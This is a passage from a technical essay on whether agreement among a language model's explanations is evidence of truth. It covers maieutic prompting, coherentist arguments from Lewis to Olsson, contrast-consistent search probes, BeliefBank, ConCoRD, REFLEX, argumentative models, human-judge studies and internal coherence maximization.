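A different model can often catch these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Maieutic prompting also uses a second model, the verifier, but it checks whether statements are compatible with each other, not whether they are true. "In any conflict there is a winner and a loser" can therefore pass the check if it is compatible with the rest of the tree.

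A bad link can produce a wrong answer even when every belief is true, as in the football tree. The verifier's label may be defensible there, since most people would say that "many teams get relegated" counts against the claim. The error comes from the rule that turns every contradiction into a strict implication with a weight of 1. Accuracy fell when Jung and colleagues weighted the clauses by the verifier's confidence, but that confidence reflects how likely one statement is to count against another, not how strongly it does so. It can be 99% even when the statement is only weak evidence against the other.

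In other cases the verifier's label is wrong, as it probably was for the objection in the food chain tree. *Maieutic Prompting* reports that the verifier scored 90.2% on MNLI. At that rate, about one label in ten would be wrong, which means about two wrong labels for the 20 ordered pairs of statements in the food chain tree and nine for the 90 in the city tree. Many of these errors would do no harm, because the pairs would have little influence on the claim. The error rate could be higher than on MNLI, since GPT-3's sentences differ from those in the dataset.

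Duplicated evidence makes a weak case look strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that GPT-3 had accepted "clubs seldom move between divisions" with a weight of 0.95, and had written two direct reasons against the football claim, "many teams get relegated" and "many teams change division", with weights of 0.60 each. The solver would answer True by 0.95 to 0.60 if the tree contained only one of the two reasons, but False by 1.20 to 0.95 if it contained both, although the paraphrase adds almost no information. Repetition also multiplies the verifier's mistakes, because a model that is wrong about a sentence is likely to be wrong about its paraphrase.

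Pruning can remove the correct side of an argument if GPT-3 judges it inconsistently. In the altered war tree, the false answer won by only 0.06 because E_F, the statement about wars without a declared victor, opposed it. If GPT-3 had judged E_F and the explanations below it inconsistently, the method would have removed that whole branch. The solver would then have had three clauses, all supporting the claim, and the false answer would have won by 0.98 with no clause violated. A true statement can also stay in the tree but have no effect on the answer, as with the statement about clubs seldom moving between divisions.

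The experts' ratings roughly separate these causes. In about 57% of the ratings of wrong answers, at least one accepted explanation was not factual, so a false belief may have contributed. In the other 43%, every accepted explanation was true, so the error must have come from the links, the verifier, repetition, pruning or a doubtful official answer. The 57% probably overstates how often false beliefs caused the error, since 35% of the ratings of right answers also included an accepted explanation that wasn't factual. Pruning's share is harder to estimate, because the experts rated only the explanations that the solver accepted, and Jung and colleagues did not publish how many of the pruned ones were true.

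## When is agreement among explanations evidence of truth?

Maieutic prompting relies on the fact that true statements cannot contradict one another. If GPT-3 accepts two conflicting statements, at least one is false, and a user can know this without checking either one. But false statements can also agree with one another, so consistency doesn't prove that statements are true. Relying on the method therefore requires a reason to expect that the most consistent statements are true.

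### Why errors should conflict

The best reason to treat agreement as evidence of truth is that wrong answers often differ from one another. There is one right answer to how many wings a butterfly has and many wrong ones, so two sources are more likely to agree if both are right than if both are wrong. Suppose three sources answer independently, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. All three give the right answer to 34.3% of questions (0.7³) and the same wrong answer to only 0.027% (10 × 0.03³), so when all three agree, they are right 99.9% of the time.

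In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that if several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story is probably true, because each witness could have told any of a huge number of false stories. He compared agreeing on a falsehood by chance to repeatedly drawing the one white marble from a large lot.

A true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, so wrong verdicts always agree with each other, but the explanations behind them can differ. This is a good reason to compare explanations instead of just counting votes. Someone who believes that every war has a victor will eventually have to account for armistices, and each further statement they make about war could contradict an earlier one.

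A false story can also be free of contradictions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson describes this as the alternative systems objection, which holds that for any coherent set of beliefs, there are conceivably others that are just as coherent but incompatible with it. In the short war tree, for example, the three relation clauses rule out 9 of the 16 possible assignments. Of the seven that remain, four make the claim false and three make it true. The solver also needs GPT-3's belief weights to choose among these seven.

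### Independent sources and copies

How much agreement is worth depends on where the statements came from. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that three sources, each right 70% of the time, all call it true. If their errors are independent, each verdict multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3:

(0.7 / 0.3)³ = 12.7, or a probability of 12.7 / 13.7 = 92.7%

If the second and third sources only repeat the first, their verdicts add no evidence, and the probability stays at 70%. The three verdicts look the same whether the sources are independent or repeat one another.

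Explanations sampled from one model fall between these cases. Sampling is random and the prompts ask for reasons on both sides, so the explanations can contain different facts. But the same parameters produce every explanation, so one misconception can affect them all.

Suppose copying is partial, so that all the samples repeat a single belief on 20% of claims and are independent on the other 80%. The repeated belief is right 70% of the time. The table gives the probability that a unanimous verdict is right.

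| Samples that agree | Independent | Shared belief on 20% of claims | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 80.1% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 83.5% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73.0% | 70.0% |

In the middle column, ten unanimous samples are weaker evidence of truth than three. Ten independent samples would all agree on only 2.8% of claims, so when they do, the most likely explanation is a shared belief.

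The published scores show that GPT-3's samples are far from independent. On the Com2Sense development set, a vote over 20 chains of thought did no better than a single chain, which was right 61.6% of the time. A vote over 20 independent chains with that accuracy would have been right about 85% of the time. On CREAK, the vote raised accuracy from 64.8% to 70.5%, but independent chains would have raised it to about 91%. Sampled chains may be slightly less accurate than the single chain, but that could hardly explain gaps of more than 20 points.

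Consistent verdicts on opposite statements are also weaker evidence of truth when errors are correlated. When maieutic prompting judged one statement in a Com2Sense pair true and the other false, both verdicts were right 79% of the time. Given its overall accuracy of 75%, the figure would have been 90% if its errors had been independent.

Dependence may also explain why accuracy in *Maieutic Prompting* stopped rising beyond three explanations per verdict.

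### Does agreement need credible sources?

Agreement among independent sources is evidence of truth only if the sources are right more often than chance. Three independent coin tosses that all come up "True" each multiply the odds by 1, so a probability of 50% stays at 50%. If three independent sources are each right only 40% of the time, their unanimous "True" lowers the probability to 23%.

Philosophers have argued over this point because of coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together and not by resting on a foundation. Lewis thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility before agreement could count for anything. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that the witnesses needed none, as long as they were independent. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, proved that Lewis was right under the usual definitions. Let A be the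 claim and E₁ and E₂ two reports of it. Suppose that neither report changes the probability of A by itself, and that once we know whether A is true, one report tells us nothing more about the other. It then follows from Bayes's theorem that

P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A)

Huemer later changed his mind, and in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he questions the definition of independence in his earlier proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also proposed a weaker definition of lacking credibility: a witness lacks credibility if their report leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does not confirm it. Under this definition, agreement between two such witnesses can raise the probability of A.

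This reply implies that a single witness does have some credibility in the ordinary sense. If a report that the other witness fails to confirm leaves the probability of A unchanged, and a confirmed report raises it, then hearing the first report alone must raise it slightly, since the other witness might confirm it.

### Is a more coherent set more likely to be true?

Even when sources are credible and independent, more coherence may not mean more truth. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with a bird called Tweety. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together poorly. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes the set more coherent because it explains why Tweety can't fly. But the larger set is less likely to be entirely true, because the added statement could be false even if the first two are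 true.

Luc Bovens and Olsson answered in 2002 that this ignores the fact that somebody reported each statement, which is itself evidence. As an invented example, suppose that of 100 animals, 1 is a penguin, 1 is another flightless bird, 49 are birds that fly and 49 are flightless animals of other kinds. Before any reports, the pair of statements "it is a bird" and "it cannot fly" has a probability of 2%, and the trio that adds "it is a penguin" has a probability of 1%. Suppose also that each statement comes from an independent source that is five times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Two reports raise the probability of the pair to 9%, and three raise the probability of the trio to 20%. The trio given its three reports is more probable than the pair given its two, because the penguin report also supports the other two statements.

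Merricks (1995) raised a different objection in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, arguing that what matters is whether a particular belief is more likely to be true as part of the more coherent set. This fits maieutic prompting well, since a user wants to know whether the claim is true, not whether every statement in the tree is.

Two later results are harder to answer. They show that no measure of coherence based only on the statements' probabilities can guarantee that the more coherent set is more likely to be true. This holds even when the sources are independent, somewhat credible, and equally reliable across the sets being compared.

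Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first in 2003, and Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a compact version. They compare two sets of three statements. Before any reports, each set has a 5% chance of being entirely true, but the remaining probability is spread differently:

| False statements | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
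| One | 30% | 20% |
| Two | 10% | 70% |
| Three | 55% | 5% |

Let x be the probability that a source makes its report if the statement is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the statement is true. A lower x means a more reliable source. If a₀ to a₃ are the four probabilities in a column, the chance that all three statements are true, given all three reports, is

a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

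Set B is more likely than set A to be entirely true when x = 0.1 (65% to 61%), but less likely when x = 0.5 (15% to 17%). Highly reliable sources almost rule out two or three errors, so the prior chance of exactly one error matters most, and it is lower in set B. With weaker sources, two errors remain a serious possibility, and set B has a 70% prior chance of two errors. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less likely than the other to be true at some level of reliability.

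Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, needed only two witnesses who say the same thing. In his model, each witness is either completely reliable, with probability r, or guesses. A guesser reports the claim with probability h, which is also the claim's probability before anyone reports it. After both witnesses have reported the claim, its probability is

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

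| Chance that a witness is reliable | Claim at 50% beforehand | Claim at 10% beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 90% | 93% |
| r = 0.1 | 60% | 33% |

If the witnesses have a good chance of being reliable, agreement on the less likely claim is more convincing, because two guessers would seldom both hit on it. If they are probably guessing, the claim's initial improbability matters more. Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure gives two identical reports a coherence of 1/h, which is 2 for the first claim and 10 for the second. It therefore ranks the second claim as more coherent in both rows, even though that claim is much less likely to be true in the bottom row. A measure with the opposite ranking fails in the top row. Olsson proved that every measure fails in this way unless it gives the two agreeing reports the same coherence regardless of the probabilities.

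Some coherentists question what the proofs hold fixed. Schupbach (2007), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, argues that other plausible conditions avoid Bovens and Hartmann's result. This strategy is risky, because holding enough fixed would make coherence a guide to truth by definition. Others accept the proofs but deny that they make coherence useless. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, under almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually also more probable. This is compatible with the proofs, which show only that greater coherence doesn't guarantee greater probability.

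### The same problem inside the model

Researchers met a similar difficulty when they tried to read a model's knowledge from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, instead of from its answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). This method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the activations for each. It then subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activations, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the two groups can't be told apart just by their final word.

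Next they trained a probe, a small function that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is its output for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, training minimizes the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the probe if the two numbers do not add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second penalizes it for giving 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, while two outputs of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. The formula does not use the right answers, but Burns and colleagues expected the search to find truth because they thought few other features in a model would have this structure.

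Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one label. A probe trained on the correct answers was right 83.7% of the time.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Their proof works for any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If h is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible, even if the probe only detects whether the number of letters is even.

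A second theorem covers real probes, which can't output exactly 0 or 1. If one takes any probe and replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any of the questions, the sum of the two outputs stays as far from 1 as before, so the first term of the loss doesn't change. The second term doesn't change either, if it is corrected to treat outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. One can therefore make the probe give any set of answers, with the same loss, by choosing which questions to flip.

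These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they can be simple or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts asking whether a film review was positive. With Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model of 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. To get a similar result with a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times.

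CCS probably worked as well as it did in 2022 because truth was often the most prominent difference left between the two texts. Burns and colleagues had also tried principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use consistency. It scored 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the extra assumption that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is gone, knowledge is the next most prominent feature. Adding "Banana" and "Shed" made that assumption false.

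More logical tests would rule out some of the other features that a probe can mistake for truth. Even a probe that separates true from false statements perfectly doesn't show which group is which, because swapping the groups leaves the loss unchanged. To find out, Burns and colleagues suggested joining a statement from each group with "and". The combined statement must be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one. A probe that counts letters would soon fail tests like this, but one that tracks a consistent person's beliefs would pass, even if that person was wrong. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remain a problem for future methods, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text. To pick out the truth, a method needs something besides logic, such as some known answers or a good reason to think that truth is the most prominent feature.

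### What carries over to maieutic prompting

The theorems about probes concern searches for a feature that happens to be consistent, so they do not apply directly to maieutic prompting. Maieutic prompting starts with GPT-3's stated verdicts, which fix the belief weights before the solver runs. If the solver could also choose the beliefs, it could give any consistent assignment a perfect score.

But the integrity test, like the CCS loss, can't distinguish a set of answers from its exact opposite. If GPT-3 reversed all its verdicts, every statement that had passed the test would still pass. To treat the tree as evidence of truth, we have to assume that GPT-3 is right more often than not when it answers "True", which is the credibility that Lewis required of witnesses.

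GPT-3 had only a little of that credibility on average. Its few-shot verdicts were right on only 54% to 60% of the benchmark claims, though it may have been better at judging its own explanations. On some claims, a common misconception makes GPT-3 wrong most of the time, which the average doesn't show. For those claims, more samples and more agreement would make a wrong answer look better supported.

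Starting from stated verdicts has another drawback. Burns and colleagues mention Jung and colleagues' method as a related use of consistency, but object that it still depends on the outputs of a model trained to imitate text. Such a model may repeat a common falsehood, along with the usual arguments for it. As Alice's opinion shows, a coherent point of view in the text may be wrong.

The impossibility results do not strictly apply to the solver's score, because it includes belief weights as well as relations. They are still a reason not to use a tree's consistency as a measure of confidence. The tree about the food chain apparently satisfied every clause, but its answer was wrong. Even credible, independent sources would not have corrected the football answer, because the fault was in the link to the claim.

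Contradictions are more dependable evidence than agreement, since they prove an error even when all the explanations come from one source. The solver must still choose which statement to reject, and this choice depends on GPT-3's confidence being higher for true statements than for false ones.

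## How do other methods choose answers by consistency or by opposed arguments?

In maieutic prompting, GPT-3 writes the statements, a separate verifier determines how they relate, and a MaxSAT solver resolves conflicts between them. Other researchers have changed each of these parts. Some took the relations from people or from the model itself, and others replaced the solver with a scoring rule or a human reader. One team used agreement to label thousands of examples at once. Comparing their results helps show when more consistent answers are also more accurate.

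### Solvers that compare answers to different questions

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), published a year before maieutic prompting, describes a system that stores a model's yes-or-no answers and corrects them together. The researchers asked Macaw, a question-answering model, about 85 animals and plants, for example whether a swallow has gills. They derived 2,612 constraints from two public databases of concepts, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish". A MaxSAT solver weighed Macaw's confidence in each answer against these constraints. When Macaw said that a pine was both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree.

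Most of the test statements were false, so Kassner and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (how many of the statements a model calls true are true) with recall (how many of the true statements it finds). The solver raised F1 from 69.3 to 85.8 and consistency, the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied, from 72.5% to 96.0%.

The test suited the solver in two ways. First, nearly all of Macaw's errors were false statements that it marked as true. It marked about 98% of the true statements as true, but only about 54% of the statements it marked as true were correct. For example, it marked as true that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules that nothing can belong to two categories are good at catching such errors. Second, Kassner and colleagues labelled only some of the facts by hand and derived the other labels from the constraints. The official answers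 therefore largely fit the constraints by design, so making Macaw's answers fit the constraints would tend to make them correct.

The gain grew as the system collected more answers to compare. After a tenth of the questions, the solver had added only 3 points to F1, compared with 16.5 at the end. But more constraints could also introduce errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak constraints linking such traits to cats together led the solver to reverse the answer.

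Collecting constraints by hand is hard to extend to new subjects. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an NLI model to find constraints, as the verifier does in maieutic prompting. Its method, ConCoRD, turns a model's candidate answers to a batch of questions into statements, then labels pairs of statements from different questions. In one example, the model's most likely answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The NLI model finds that these answers conflict, and the solver changes the second to Kabul.

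ConCoRD also weights its clauses differently. If the model gives an answer probability p, and the NLI model gives a relation probability q, then

gain from accepting the answer = β ln(p / (1 − p))

cost of violating the relation = −(1 − β) ln(1 − q)

where β sets how much to trust each model. These weights are logarithms of odds or probabilities, so they have no ceiling. With β = 0.5, an answer at 99% has a weight of 2.3 and two answers at 90% have 2.2 together, so the single answer wins, as it should if all three are independent. The weights in maieutic prompting favour the pair. A firm answer can also override a doubtful relation in ConCoRD, which is practically impossible in maieutic prompting.

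Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the BeliefBank questions with two sizes of Macaw. With the smaller, F1 rose from 83.1 to 91.4 and consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. Their starting score for Macaw is much higher than in *BeliefBank*, so the two methods' final scores are not comparable. When they gave the solver the hand-gathered constraints instead of the NLI model's relations, the smaller Macaw's answers were slightly more consistent (93.4%) but less accurate (F1 of 86.2). On questions about pictures, where the official answers did not come from any constraints, ConCoRD raised the accuracy of two other models from 65.6% to 70.6% and from 78.4% to 80.4%.

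### More consistent, but no more accurate

BeliefBank and ConCoRD compare a model's answers to questions it did not write. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, which is closer to maieutic prompting because the model writes the statements. For each option in a multiple-choice question, the model writes premises that together would imply that option, then premises for those premises. It does the same for the negation of each statement. The resulting belief graphs had more than 350 statements on average, while a maieutic tree in the main experiments had at most 19.

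A rule in a belief graph can have several premises, so REFLEX could combine "penguins live in cold places" with "Miami is warm". A verifier that compares only two statements at a time cannot do this.

REFLEX uses one 11-billion-parameter model, Entailer, to write the premises, judge whether each statement is true, and judge whether the premises imply the conclusion. Kassner and colleagues object that maieutic prompting doesn't check the relations between statements with the model that wrote them, so the solver may enforce rules that this model would judge false. REFLEX does check the relations this way, but it has no second model to check them independently.

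They tested whether the solver made Entailer's answers more consistent and more accurate on three sets of questions:

| Question set | Questions | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

Entailer's beliefs broke its own rules 65% to 76% less often, but the net gain in accuracy was only about five correct answers over all 1,623 questions. Kassner and colleagues describe this as better consistency without harm to accuracy. They value it because each answer now follows from reasons that a user can inspect.

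As in maieutic prompting, the solver must rely on the model's confidence to decide which belief or rule to reject. One question was which kind of water reservoir could always provide freshwater. Entailer at first correctly rejected river deltas. But it had high confidence that a river delta is a kind of reservoir, and that a reservoir could always provide freshwater. The solver restored consistency by changing the correct answer to a wrong one, just as a single false belief reversed the answer in the altered war tree.

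Other failures came from bad rules. Entailer derived "some people don't mind not breathing for an hour" from "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement". Kassner and colleagues inspected 50 wrong answers and found that the most common causes were false beliefs and missing rules, at about 30% each.

Entailer's scoring without the solver also left less room for improvement. Entailer chose the option it was most confident in, so it already treated the options as alternatives. A repair could affect accuracy only by changing which option ranked first. In BeliefBank, by contrast, Macaw could label every statement true, and the solver could correct each one separately.

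The source of the relations may also matter. BeliefBank used constraints from human-built databases, and ConCoRD used an NLI model trained on labelled sentence pairs. Both brought in information that the question-answering model may have lacked, whereas REFLEX took everything from Entailer. Maieutic prompting fits this pattern, since its accuracy on Com2Sense fell by 6.9 points without the verifier. These methods were tried on different models and questions, so the pattern is only suggestive.

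Accuracy can also improve when consistency does not. In another BeliefBank experiment, Kassner and colleagues used no solver, but gave Macaw three of its earlier answers about the same animal or plant with each new question. F1 rose from 69.3 to 77.8, while consistency stayed at about 72%.

### Scoring arguments by degree

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) gives each statement a strength between 0 and 1, whereas a MaxSAT solver labels every statement true or false. A language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it and, in a deeper version, one for and one against each of those arguments. The model then gives each argument a base score for how convincing it is. A fixed rule called DF-QuAD uses these scores to compute strengths from the bottom of the tree up to the claim, and the method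 labels the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5.

If several arguments with strengths v₁, v₂ and so on are on the same side, their combined strength is

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

Let b be a statement's base score, s the combined strength of its supporting arguments, and a that of the arguments attacking it. Its final strength is

b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s ≥ a

b − b(a − s) if a > s

To apply this to the short war tree, suppose that the two statements GPT-3 judged consistently have base scores equal to their belief weights, and that the other two start at a neutral 0.5. (Freedman and colleagues would ask the model for the scores.)

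| Statement | Base score | Support | Attack | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E_TF: the loser may be unclear | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| E_T: there is always a victor and a loser | 0.50 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| E_F: many wars had no declared victor | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Q: war cannot have a tie | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.045 |

The claim comes out false, as it did in the MaxSAT calculation. The refutation E_TF did not change the margin there, but it does affect the result here. Without E_TF, E_T would keep its strength of 0.50, and the claim would end at 0.29 instead of 0.045.

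Graded scoring doesn't protect against a false belief. In the altered war tree, GPT-3 accepted "in any conflict there is a winner and a loser" with a weight of 0.98. This would raise E_T, the score for the claim, to 0.99, compared with 0.92 against it. The claim's final score would be 0.535, which counts as true.

DF-QuAD handles repetition better than the solver. In the invented football example, the solver counted each of two paraphrased reasons in full and answered False. DF-QuAD combines their weights of 0.60 each into 0.84, which is less than the 0.95 for the claim, so the answer is True. Four such paraphrases would reverse it.

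DF-QuAD also has no strict contradictions. An attack only lowers the claim's strength, so "many teams get relegated" and the football claim can both stay above 0.5. A true argument can still have a low base score, because the model is prompted to rate how well it supports or refutes the claim as well as whether it is correct.

But the prompt also determines which side an argument counts for. If a model is asked to attack a claim and instead writes an argument supporting it, that argument still counts as an attack, and a low score can only reduce its effect. The version of maieutic prompting without a verifier had the same problem.

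Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, one about common misconceptions, one requiring several steps of reasoning, and one about medicine. These are the averages over all 21 combinations, calculated from their results:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking for a verdict | 66.4% |
| Asking for the model's confidence in the claim | 65.7% |
| Chain of thought | 68.1% |
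| Arguments with a neutral claim, one level | 60.4% |
| Arguments with a neutral claim, two levels | 61.6% |
| Arguments plus confidence in the claim, one level | 66.0% |
| Arguments plus confidence in the claim, two levels | 65.4% |

On average, the arguments added almost nothing to the model's confidence in the claim, and accuracy was about 5 points lower when the answer depended on the arguments alone. Adding a second level of arguments made little difference, whereas a second level raised maieutic prompting's accuracy on Com2Sense by 11.2 points. This may be because argumentative language models have no integrity test or separate verifier, but the two methods were never tested on the same model and claims. A larger model, GPT-4o, was right on 85% of the medical claims when asked directly and on at most 83% with arguments.

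Freedman and colleagues also aimed to let users correct the system. They proved that raising the base score of an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's final strength, and that raising the base score of an argument against it never increases that strength. In one example, a user lowers the score of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5, and the answer changes from False to the correct one, True. Such corrections work only if the user can recognize a bad argument.

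### When a person is the judge

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 participants each judge 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection written to fool readers. They split the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that gave a verdict, both the passages and that explanation, or two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT had the same passages when it wrote the explanations.

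With only the claims, people were right 59% of the time. The passages raised this to 73% and the single explanation to 74%, and people with the explanation needed only 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But they tended to accept the explanation whether or not it was right:

| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
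| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

The columns show whether the single explanation was right or wrong, even for people who did not see it. Showing both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when that explanation was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points when it was right. If these figures stayed the same, two explanations would be better overall only when the model was right less than 60% of the time (21 / (21 + 14)). ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so people would have done better with one explanation. GPT-3's few-shot verdicts in the maieutic experiments were right only 54% to 60% of the time, so the argument for asking for both sides was stronger there.

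Two opposed explanations can mislead because a model can write a convincing case for a false claim. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT correctly wrote in its explanation against the claim that Torre ranked fifth, but in its explanation in favour, it repeated that he ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia. A reader with only these two explanations had little basis for telling which was right.

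In other cases, the explanation for the wrong answer included a fact that supported the right one. Asked to refute a true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, ChatGPT wrote that Neptune has 14 and that this contradicts the claim. In 26.9% of the reasons people gave for their judgments, they said they chose an answer because both explanations supported it. In 41.8%, they said they chose the side that seemed more convincing. Si and colleagues found no significant advantage of two explanations over the Wikipedia passages, and concluded that reading the passages was more reliable, though slower.

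### Labelling a whole set of questions at once

The methods described so far all use consistency to correct a model's answers and leave the model unchanged. Wen, Ankner and colleagues used it to produce training data in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), takes a large set of unlabeled examples of one task, such as 2,560 solutions to mathematics problems. It searches for the set of True and False labels that fit together best, then trains the model on the labeled examples.

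"Fitting together" mainly means mutual predictability. For each example x with label y, the model sees the other examples with their labels and calculates the probability of y. The score of a set of labels is

U = α × (sum of log P(y | x, all other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The contradictions come from very simple rules. Two different answers to a question can't both be true, and if response A is better than B, B can't be better than A.

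Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements. One says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another says the reverse. The other two make the same pair of claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Of the 16 ways to label the four statements true or false, four avoid contradictions. Two of these favor honesty and cheating, or lying and correct code, so the labels for one pair are a poor guide to the labels for the other. The remaining two favor honesty and correct code, or lying and cheating. Both are logically consistent, but the first scores higher because the model associates "harmless" with honesty.

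A real dataset has too many possible sets of labels to score them all. ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction. It keeps the change if U rises. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower U so it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels.

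Wen and colleagues compared models trained on these labels with models trained on correct or human ones:

| Task | ICM's labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
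| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

CCS, Burns and colleagues' logical-consistency probe, scored 67.0%, 63.0% and 53.0% on the first three tasks. People were right only 60% of the time on the blog posts, so ICM drew out an ability that human labels would not have revealed.

They also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons between responses, and trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with those labels. On average it scored about as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and coding. Both assistants were scored by a reward model that Anthropic used in production, which was based on Claude 4 Opus.

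In a maieutic tree, a claim gains support from explanations that imply it. ICM writes no explanations, and a label instead gains support by fitting a pattern in the labels of unrelated questions. Logical rules play only a minor part in ICM. When Wen and colleagues removed them, accuracy on the questions about misconceptions fell only moderately, but on the comparisons between responses, the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

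Maieutic prompting works on a single claim and gives reasons the user can read, but each new claim needs a new tree. ICM needs many examples of the same task and gives no reasons, but once the model is trained, it can answer new questions directly.

| Method | Source of statements | Source of relations | How conflicts are settled | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maieutic prompting | GPT-3's explanations | Verifier | MaxSAT | 9 to 11 points more accurate than the best other prompting method |
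| BeliefBank | Answers to supplied questions | Constraints from concept databases | MaxSAT | F1 up 16.5, consistency up 23.5 points |
| ConCoRD | Answers to supplied questions | NLI model | MaxSAT | F1 up 8.3, consistency up 8.5 points (smaller Macaw) |
| REFLEX | Premises written by the model | The same model | MaxSAT | Consistency up 8 to 11 points, accuracy unchanged |
| Argumentative language models | Arguments written by the model | Fixed by the prompt | DF-QuAD | About as accurate as asking directly |
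| Explanations for both verdicts | ChatGPT, using Wikipedia | Human reader | Human reader | Less misplaced trust, but no significant gain over Wikipedia passages |
| ICM | Unlabelled examples | The model's predictions and simple rules | Search, then training | Within about 1 point of training on correct labels on three tasks |

### When the most predictable labels are wrong

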